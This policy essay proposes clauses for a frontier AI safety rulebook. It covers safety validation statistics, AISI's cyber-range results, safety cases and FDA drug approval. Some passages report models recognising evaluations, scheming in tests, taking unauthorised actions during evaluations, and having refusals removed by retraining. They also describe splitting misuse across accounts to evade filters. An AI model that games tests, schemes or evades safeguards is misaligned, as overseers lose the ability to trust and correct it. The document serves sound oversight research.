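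Companies sometimes delay models without a rule requiring it. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition leaves Anthropic to decide when it has done enough, so a rulebook would need a condition that an outsider can check.

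> If a model crosses a threshold and the required safeguards are not ready, the developer must not release it or expand its internal use. The developer may proceed once the reviewer confirms that the safeguards have passed the required test. The developer may not raise a threshold for a model after testing begins.

Finally, the rulebook must specify who inside the company can approve a release and who can block it. In the EU Code's model structure, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, and a board committee oversees both. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve a release if the case for it depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.

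The chief executive and a named risk officer must both sign each release decision. The risk officer may not manage research or sales, and only the board may dismiss that officer.

### Where existing texts agree

| Chapter | Company policies, METR | EU Code, Samwald and colleagues | Anthropic | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Not compared | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Public models and the riskiest internal ones | General-purpose AI | Differ |
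| Risks | Mostly biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons, AI sabotage, automated AI research | Cyberattacks, biological threats, manipulation, loss of control | Agree on biological weapons, differ on the rest |
| Thresholds | 9 of 12 | Company sets measurable levels | Four, mostly in words | "Yellow lines" for warning, "red lines" for unacceptable risk | Agree on having them |
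| Tests | 7 of 12 promise full elicitation | Detailed rules, usually with outside evaluators | Company chooses; outside review in some cases | Results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone | Differ |
| Safeguards | 12 of 12 | Must withstand attack | Strong argument that they work | Stronger in the yellow zone | Agree |
| Weight security | 11 of 12 | Minimum attacker defined | Rises with capability | Part of risk reduction | Agree |
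| Documentation | Not compared | Report to the AI Office for each model | Public report every 3–6 months | General transparency measures | Differ |
| Incidents | Not compared | 2 to 15 days | No reporting deadline | Emergency measures | Differ |
| Later changes | Not compared | New assessment for major changes | Next report, or sooner for a much more capable model | Continued monitoring | Differ |
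| Stopping | 9 of 12 for release, 8 for development | Until risks are acceptable | Firm only in two situations | Suspension in the red zone | Differ |
| Responsibility | 12 of 12 have some accountability | Risk monitoring separate from research and products | Chief executive and risk officer | Internal governance measures | Agree in outline |
| One passing score for all developers | None | None | None | None | Gap |
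| Who tests an agent built from several companies' models | Not compared | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Gap |

The policies agree mostly on which elements to include. METR's counts record whether a policy contains an element, so a strict threshold counts the same as a lenient one. In its March 2025 edition, METR noted no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. The policies grew slightly more alike by December, when all 12 had some form of accountability, up from ten.

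The EU Code is the obvious starting point because it addresses almost every chapter. When the Code was released, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it might shape expectations well beyond Europe. The Shanghai framework would fit into the Code fairly easily, since its red zone serves roughly the same purpose as the Code's ban on proceeding when risks are unacceptable.

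### Training compute or test scores

Drafters of the coverage chapter have to choose whether to define the models covered by the computing power used to train them or by what they can do. Computing power has the advantage that a developer knows it before training starts. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A company planning a slightly larger model would know that it had to secure the model's weights and book evaluators, and an inspector could check the company's figures against its chips and electricity bills.

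But compute becomes a worse guide to ability over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a tenth as many in about 27 months, which is the EU threshold. A small model can also learn from the answers of a large one, and a specialised model for designing proteins may be dangerous without coming near either threshold.

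Test scores would identify these models, but they are available only after training, when the developer may already be using the model internally. Someone also has to test every model that might qualify, and a developer that wants to avoid the rules has an incentive to test carelessly. Public test questions often end up in training data, which can make a weak model look capable.

Using both a compute threshold and a score seems better than using only one. The threshold can cover large models before training, and the score can add small ones, as in the sample coverage clause. To keep costs down, the rulebook could require scoring only for models above a tenth of the compute threshold, models trained on a covered model's answers, and specialised biological models. It could then lift the heaviest duties for large models that turn out to be harmless.

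### Fixed numbers or developers' own thresholds

Shared numerical thresholds would stop a company from raising its own threshold just before a launch. Without them, as Anthropic concedes, companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

A rule can set a precise threshold that anyone can check and still be too lenient. In August 2025, xAI's framework accepted a model for release if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

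Anthropic's history is the best evidence for leaving thresholds to developers. Its first policy set elicitation effort at 1% of compute and required a sixfold safety buffer. The company dropped both figures in October 2024, saying that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. One of its current thresholds for automated AI research is met when the rate of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A standards body would have had the same trouble and would probably have made revisions more slowly.

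That argument is strong for automated research and loss of control, where no one has a test whose score clearly corresponds to the danger. For those risks, a written argument judged by an outsider is the best available option. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where a test on a practice network gives a fairly clear result. There the rulebook could set a threshold for each edition of the test and have it expire after a year, so that an outdated threshold would not stay in force if the committee was too busy to update it. Developers could always choose a stricter threshold.

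### Catastrophic risks only, or present harms too

Most company policies focus on events that could kill many people or do comparable damage, but Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and Nvidia's includes large-scale discrimination.

One argument for a short list is that governments could agree on it more easily. They have very different views on privacy and acceptable speech, but none wants individuals to have biological weapons. Many countries also already regulate privacy and discrimination, and these harms often depend on how the deployer uses the model. The same model may be harmless in a translation service but discriminatory in software that ranks job applicants. A longer list would also mean more work for a small number of skilled evaluators.

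Supporters of a longer list can reply that present harms already have victims, while catastrophic ones are still forecasts. The two kinds of harm are also not clearly separate. If a chatbot seriously damaged the mental health of one user in 100,000, a service with a billion users would harm 10,000 people, though no single case would count as a catastrophe. The EU Code includes public mental health, privacy and discrimination among the risks that companies must consider, but treats them as systemic only if they are specific to the most advanced models and have a large effect. The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers discrimination and privacy as well as loss of control. A rulebook that ignored such harms would therefore be harder for China to accept, and probably for the EU too.

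The chapters do not all need to cover the same risks. Required tests and delays could apply only to catastrophic risks, while incident reporting could cover any serious harm. The EU Code already partly takes this approach, since harm to a single person's mental health can trigger a report. If the reports showed a pattern, the drafters could add a test for it, but people would get hurt before the test existed.

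### A model that never leaves its developer

Suppose Company A uses its new model only internally, to write the code for the next one. The EU Code prohibits even internal use if the risks are unacceptable, but it requires a report to the AI Office only when a model goes on the market. An internal model may therefore get only lighter tests, with no report. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. The company has 30 days from that decision to publish, and a fast model can write a great deal of code in that time.

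The sample coverage clause is better because it applies from the first use other than testing. But Company A could describe months of useful work as testing, and a model can do damage during a real test, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face breach. The clause should therefore count any work as use if the company keeps the output, and the chapters on security and incidents should apply from the start of training.

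Rules are harder to enforce for a model that stays inside the company than for a public one, because there are no customers to notice a problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some who have access much like an employee's. These evaluators may be the only outsiders who know such a model exists.

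### An open-weight model that others modify

If Company A publishes its weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Retraining a model with 100 billion parameters on ten million tokens of harmful answers takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of that threshold.

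The sample coverage clause would still cover the modified version if it scored above the mark, but an anonymous person who uploads it will not hire an independent evaluator. The rule therefore has to apply before the original release, and Company A should have to test a version that its evaluators have retrained to remove the safeguards. The EU Code comes close to this, since it requires safeguards to withstand such retraining and suit the way the company distributes the model.

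For models above a threshold, this would amount to a ban on publishing weights until someone invents safeguards that survive retraining. Researchers would lose models whose internals they can study, and hospitals would lose models they can run without sending patients' data to another company. Only the most severe risks justify losses this large, which is another reason to keep the list for required delays short.

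Published weights also affect other companies' duties. The EU Code exempts a model from its security rules if anyone can download a more capable one, so a single release of a very capable open model could free several companies from having to secure their weaker models. This makes sense for abilities that the open model shares, but a closed model could be weaker overall and still be better at biology. The exemption should apply to each risk separately.

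### An agent built from several companies' models

Suppose a cyberattack has two independent stages, finding a way into a network and writing the code to exploit it. Company A's model succeeds at the first stage 90% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, so it completes the attack in 18% of attempts. Company B's model has these rates reversed, so it also completes 18%. Both are below the 20% threshold. If a start-up then connects the models so that each does the stage it is good at, the combined agent succeeds in 81% of attempts.

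Neither the sample clauses nor the EU Code covers the start-up, because both apply only to models and the start-up has not trained one. The Code does require developers to consider the other software their models will foreseeably work with, and it lists interactions with other AI models as a source of risk. But neither developer has a clear duty to test its model together with its competitor's, and after an attack each would have only half of the record.

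> Anyone who combines models from different developers into an agent that can act without human approval must test the whole agent before use, and keep a log of which model took each action.

A start-up with three employees could keep the log, but it could hardly run a serious cyberattack test. It would make more sense for Company A and Company B to do most of the testing, each pairing its model with the best partner model sold to the public. They would have to compare the pair's score with the partner's score alone, since almost any model looks dangerous when paired with a very capable one. Here the partner alone scores 18% and the pair scores 81%, so each model adds 63 percentage points to the other's score.

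## What safety validation can show

Most of the sample clauses depend on a test result, so they are only as reliable as the tests. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which gathers evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. A system can meet its specification and still be unsafe, because the specification may leave out something that matters.

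Suppose the specification for Company A's filter requires it to block at least 95% of a fixed list of 1,000 requests for help breaking into networks. If the filter blocks 960 of them, Company A has verified it. But an attacker can split the job into harmless-looking questions that aren't on the list, so the filter may stop very few real attacks. Verification is usually easier than validation because the specification defines a pass, while validation requires someone to decide what to measure and how much risk to accept.

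### From a safety claim to a decision

Company A also wants to launch an app that uses its model to answer the public's questions about medicines. A standard for validating the app would have to cover seven things, starting with the claim Company A wants to make and ending with the decision that follows.

| What the standard must cover | Company A's medicines app |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | The app very rarely recommends a dangerous dose |
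| Conditions of use | Adults asking in English, with this version of the model and no other tools |
| Measure | Share of answers that recommend more than the maximum dose on the label |
| Test | 3,000 questions picked at random from those that trial users asked, with two pharmacists checking each answer |
| Threshold | 1 in 1,000 |
| Uncertainty | The 95% upper bound on the failure rate must be below the threshold |
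| Decision | Release the app if it passes; otherwise fix it and test it again on new questions |

If Company A could decide any of these after seeing the results, it could make almost any product pass. It might decide that the two questions the app got wrong were unrealistic, or that 1 in 500 was safe enough. A standard should therefore require the company to write down all seven before the test starts, much as researchers register clinical trials in advance.

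The measure in this example is narrower than the claim. A normal dose of some medicines is dangerous for people with kidney disease, so the app could pass and still harm patients. More testing with the same measure would not fix this, because the pharmacists would still not count those doses as errors.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

If the app gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If *p* were any higher, a test with no dangerous answers would be even less likely.

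Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is about 1 in 1,000, and the app just passes. One dangerous answer would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 in 1,000, and the app would fail.

If people ask the app 10 million questions a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000. To lower that limit to one a day, Company A would need 30 million trials without a dangerous answer. At a minute per answer, one pharmacist would need about 280 working years to check them.

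The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the questions resemble those of real users, that the pharmacists notice every dangerous answer, and that the app does not change afterwards. It also assumes that Company A ran the test only once. AI tests often break these assumptions.

Writing 3,000 different questions is expensive, so a tester might write 100 and produce 30 rewordings of each. If the model treats all the rewordings of a question alike, the test contains only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3%, or 300,000 dangerous answers a day. If the pharmacists miss half of the dangerous answers, the original bound doubles to 20,000 a day. Repeating the test can also make the result misleading. An app that fails exactly once in 1,000 answers has only a 5% chance of passing, but a company that tests it 14 times without disclosing the repeats has about an even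 chance of at least one pass.

Safeguards have no fixed failure rate against deliberate misuse, because attackers look for the questions that work. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, and the refusal rate per request is a poor guide to whether a patient attacker will succeed.

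### How a test can mislead

A test is valid if it measures what the safety claim is about. A common fault is to put clear questions directly to a model, when real users describe their problems badly and misread the answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, some of whom could consult a language model. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that could use any sources it liked. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test without users would miss this problem in any model.

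Testers can also make too little effort to draw out what a model can do, and a company that wants a low score can stop the test early. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of seven models on two simulated networks under different token limits. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. An attacker needs only more money, not special skill, to do the same.

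AISI's own forecasts have quickly become outdated. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the February estimate came from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and that newer models soon exceeded the trend it projected.

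A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) also becomes less useful once models solve nearly all of it, or once the answers leak into training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Leaked answers might explain the gap, or the newer flaws may be harder. Either way, the old version can no longer distinguish a very good model from a better one. Harder tests can still separate models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a security company, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

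The hardest problem to fix is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. The study measured recognition and did not establish that the models behaved differently as a result.

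OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, have come closer to addressing that question. They trained models to stop scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of their own, and cut the rate in tests from over 10% to under 1%. But they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models detecting that they were being tested. This would be like pharmacists checking the medicines app's answers only when the model could detect that they were checking.

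Two competent testers can also get opposite results. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within users' limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, AISI reported simulations in which GPT-6 Astra took a certain kind of unauthorised action more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Both can be correct because the tests put the model in different situations. A rulebook that accepted either test alone would give a misleading picture of the model.

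Finally, a company may change the model after testing it. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as giving medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, as Bengio and colleagues note. For the medicines app, even a 10-point increase would be a hundred times the threshold. Yet a product manager might see a friendlier tone as a minor change that needs no new safety test.

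### The December 2026 cyber range results

AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, shows the value and limits of a well-built test. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones. That range simulates a 32-step attack that The Decoder says would take human experts about 20 hours, and AISI had planted a route into the network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has much stronger defences and no planted route.

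AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and a technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

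The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Each model started on one machine with no login details for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave it no further guidance. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. The limit of 2.5 million tokens in AISI's February estimates would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra's median run after about 3% of the tokens it needed.

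Several test conditions differed from those of a real attack, and they did not all make the task easier.

| Condition in the test | Compared with a real attack by a member of the public |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against cyber misuse switched off | Easier |
| Automated defences, but no security team responding | Easier |
| A setup error gave early access to internal systems | Easier |
| One Windows protection off, and software updates from before September 2026 | Easier |
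| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No human guiding the model | Harder |

The setup error matters most for interpreting the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect began with a foothold inside the network. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from there, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version.

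The result still shows a lot about capability. Even one success would show that a model can do the task, whereas a failure may only mean that the tester gave up too soon. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Both Astra models also devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

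Twelve successes in 12 runs are less conclusive about how often the attack works. By the same arithmetic as for the medicines app, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network could be as low as 78%. The runs also all used the same network, so they provide little evidence of how the rate would vary across real companies.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold, the highest in its framework, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's result supports the view that both models meet the second condition, and therefore OpenAI's decision to rate them Critical. It cannot show whether they meet the first, because Zero Energy is one simulated network. Under the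 sample threshold clause, a comparable score would require safeguards before release and an outside review before internal use.

The test could not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is safe in use. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards and extra vetting for people who want fuller access, according to Thesis9. Judging whether the public is safe would require testing how well those safeguards resist a determined attacker, how easily criminals could take over a vetted user's account, and whether a security team would notice the model before it did damage. AISI also did not measure how much the model would help a human attacker, which could matter more than what it does alone.

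The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK agency that reviewed the range's design. Without waiting for those answers, it warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. The warning is reasonable because a network's owner has to prepare for attackers who use a stolen or less protected model. But it does not show that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra is unsafe to sell.

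### Building a safety case

A developer needs a way to combine results like these with evidence about its safeguards. Many researchers recommend a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case covers a single system, unlike a company's safety framework. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could use safety cases to decide whether to release a system, and regulators could use them to check compliance.

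Safety cases often separate claims, arguments and evidence, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for this format. If Company A wanted to release a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, a very short safety case might look like this.

The claim is that Company A's online service will not enable unskilled users to break into defended company networks. The argument is that the model can carry out such attacks, but the filter refuses almost all requests for them, and staff close the accounts of people who keep trying before they can finish an attack. The evidence comes from testing. An outside team spent 200 hours trying to defeat the filter and got answers to 3% of prohibited requests. Staff closed each of the team's accounts within an hour, and the fastest attack in testing took five hours. The rebuttal is that an attacker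 could split the work among 20 accounts, so that no single account looked suspicious.

The evidence does not address the rebuttal, because the outside team never tried using many accounts at once. Company A could test that, require proof of identity, or limit its claim to attackers with a single account. The argument is useful here because it exposes a missing test that a table of scores would have hidden.

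The argument a developer can make for a model's safety depends on what the model can do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being capable, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. After Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is unable to attack a hardened network. The company's case has to rest on the safeguards, which are harder to test because attackers can adapt to them.

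*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) deals with adaptation by having the developer continue to measure the risk after release. The developer tries to show that it could notice a weakening safeguard and respond before the risk exceeds a threshold. The example allows one month for this, a figure the paper describes as arbitrary. A month would probably be too long for a flaw that lets anyone run a 15-hour attack.

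Reviewers can also work through a standard list of rebuttals. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) covers, for example, whether a word such as "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the main claim than in the supporting claims, and whether the developer looked for evidence against its own conclusion. In Company A's case, a reviewer should ask what "unskilled" means, because the outside team were experts.

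### Criticisms of safety cases

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI usually start too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before it enters service are only part of the evidence. AI developers, by contrast, tend to finish a model, look for dangerous behaviour and argue that it is safe because they found none. Safety engineers usually list the hazards first and then show how the design deals with each one, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes.

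This criticism is strong, but it applies to how people write safety cases for AI now, and Feakins and colleagues want to improve the method, not abandon it. Their own example includes evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring. Company A could add its choice of training data and explain why it did not remove material about hacking. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers understand why an engine part fails under stress, while nobody can fully explain why a language model gives a particular answer. Careful decisions during training are therefore weaker evidence of safety than careful engine design, and developers have to rely more on testing.

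Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that the safety case format biases the people who use it. A researcher whose task is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. A reader of Redwood Research's blog replied that a different name would change little, because staff who leave extreme dangers out of a safety case would also leave them out of a "risk report". The reader is probably right about the name, but what researchers are assigned to argue still matters. Company A could have a separate team write the rebuttals and judge that team by the flaws it finds.

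A related danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a long document satisfies an inspector without making anything safer. Any compulsory report carries this risk, even a table of test scores. A safety case at least sets out the reasoning, so a competent reviewer can find the weak step. But a safety case might be worse than a simple test if the reviewer is incompetent, because a confidently written argument can make poor evidence look convincing.

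Other critics point out that safety cases come from industries whose main dangers are accidents, such as nuclear power. With AI, a hacker may study the safety case for gaps, and so might a model that resists correction by its developer. Defenders can reply by assuming the worst, for example that the model is hostile, and showing that the controls would still hold. This makes the argument much more reliable, but the developer may not be able to complete it for a very capable model.

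Even a sound safety argument leaves some risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept that risk. Safety engineers usually assess risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that if one possible outcome is human extinction, the severity seems infinite, however small the probability. They propose using a principle from British safety regulation, under which companies reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They also observe that other industries can derive detailed requirements from established standards, which frontier AI lacks. Safety cases cannot replace a rulebook, because reviewers need common requirements to judge them by.

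### What a standard could require now

Standards bodies could already write rules about how developers run and report tests. A developer should state its claim, measure and threshold in advance, count every attempt, and report the number of independent scenarios as well as the number of trials. It should name the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the limits on time, tokens and tools. The testers should match the skill of plausible attackers, as the EU Code already requires. These rules require no new science, and they would have made most of the misleading results above easier to spot.

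The necessary statistical methods also already exist. A rulebook could require testers to report an upper bound on the failure rate instead of only the observed rate, and ban repeat tests on the same questions. Testers who want to stop early should fix the stopping rule before they begin. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that runs a test until its results are precise enough.

As well as letting thresholds expire, a standard could require new, secret benchmark questions once the best models solve most of the old ones. However, outsiders cannot check a secret test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the US government's cyber benchmark for being classified and for having one official both set the threshold and decide which models exceed it. A sensible compromise would be to keep the questions secret, publish the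 method and let an independent group examine both.

Rules for containing dangerous tests should not be delayed either. AISI found unauthorised behaviour by an AI agent during a routine comparison of two ranges, which involved seven models and 122 runs. It has since tightened the security of its evaluations. A standard could require testers to isolate the system and monitor the model while it works.

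Passing scores are harder to set. For the medicines app, a committee could choose a defensible threshold, because each failure is visible and doctors know roughly how much harm an overdose does. For hacking, it could use results on a range such as Zero Energy to trigger safeguards, but no one knows how to convert a success rate on that range into an expected number of real attacks. The committee would need results from several networks with active defenders, and from people working with the model, before it could set a score below which release was safe.

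Loss of control still calls for a written argument instead of a passing score, partly because a model that recognises tests may behave safely in 3,000 trials and then differently when working for a customer. Developers can report how often their models appear to recognise a test, and compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use. But a passing score would require a reliable way to tell whether a model is behaving differently because it is being tested, and researchers do not have one yet.

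## How drug approval divides work between regulators and doctors

Drug regulation combines required tests, a standard way of reporting the results, and an authority that can refuse a product. In the United States, that authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must review the tests before a company may sell a new medicine. Scholars call this arrangement approval regulation. Once a drug is on sale, doctors make most decisions about its use.

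Suppose a company has discovered a compound that might prevent migraines, and wants to sell it as a daily tablet.

### From the laboratory to the first volunteers

The company's scientists first choose the compound, test it in cells and animals, and work out a dose that should be safe to try in a person. The company then asks the FDA for permission to begin testing it in people. Its application contains the animal results, manufacturing details, a plan for each proposed study, and any data from earlier use in people.

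The FDA has 30 days to examine the application, and the trial may start if the agency does not object. According to *Step 3*, an FDA guide to clinical research, officials can delay or stop a trial for reasons such as an unreasonable risk to volunteers or unqualified researchers. They rarely do so, and more often send comments on how to improve the study.

An ethics committee, which US law calls an institutional review board, must also approve the trial. It has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The board reads the consent form, compares the risks with the likely benefits, and can refuse a trial that the FDA has allowed. The doctors running the trial decide whether each volunteer meets the entry criteria and when to take someone off the drug for safety. Volunteers decide whether to join and may leave at any time.

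The FDA is trying to shorten this stage. In June 2026, its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposed a pilot programme in which companies would prepare applications with a research institution and submit them in parts. The agency formally announced the programme in September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

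### Three phases of trials

The FDA gives these typical figures for trials before approval.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy | Several months | Find a tolerable dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works | 25–30% |

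Multiplying the last column shows that only about 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three phases.

In Phase 3, the migraine company might randomly assign 1,500 patients to the tablet or a placebo and count the days each patient has a migraine. Neither the patients nor their doctors would know who was taking which. The company designs the trial and may ignore the FDA's suggestions, but it has good reason to listen because the FDA will later judge the results.

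The FDA also checks whether the data are genuine. Its inspectors compare the data that trial doctors reported to the company with patients' medical records and laboratory results. The FDA has said that it carries out 300 to 400 of these inspections a year and finds serious violations, such as falsified data, in about 3% of them. It can bar the doctors responsible from running further trials.

For decades the FDA usually wanted two successful Phase 3 trials. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, so its chance of doing so in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, give this calculation in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, but announce that one trial plus confirmatory evidence will normally be enough. They argue that scientists now understand much better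 how drugs work, and that a second trial can take years and may cost $30 million to $150 million. The agency may still ask for two trials if a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial has a weakness.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because the most common number of studies behind a new approval had already fallen to one in 2017, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026). But biological understanding is a weaker substitute for a second trial than Prasad and Makary suggest. Most drugs that reach Phase 3 have a plausible mechanism and encouraging early results, yet by the FDA's figures at least 70% of them go no further. Companies drop some for commercial reasons, but many don't work well enough.

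The FDA's draft guideline *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Under it, the FDA accepts early-phase results as confirmation only if the main trial is highly persuasive. Otherwise the company needs stronger confirmatory evidence from another source.

### The application and the FDA's decision

If the trials succeed, the company applies for permission to sell the tablet. The application must include every study, even those that went badly, and a proposed label. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The review then takes six to ten months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Doctors and statisticians on the FDA's staff examine the trials, pharmacologists examine the animal studies, and inspectors visit the factory. The team makes a recommendation, and a senior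 official decides.

No drug is completely safe, so the FDA judges whether the benefits outweigh the known risks for the proposed use. A risk of severe nausea might be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a tablet for mild headaches. If the evidence is not good enough, the FDA sends the company a letter explaining the problems. The company can then run another trial, correct the application, ask for a hearing or give up.

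For serious diseases without a satisfactory treatment, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test result that is likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in further studies, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the company fails to do so.

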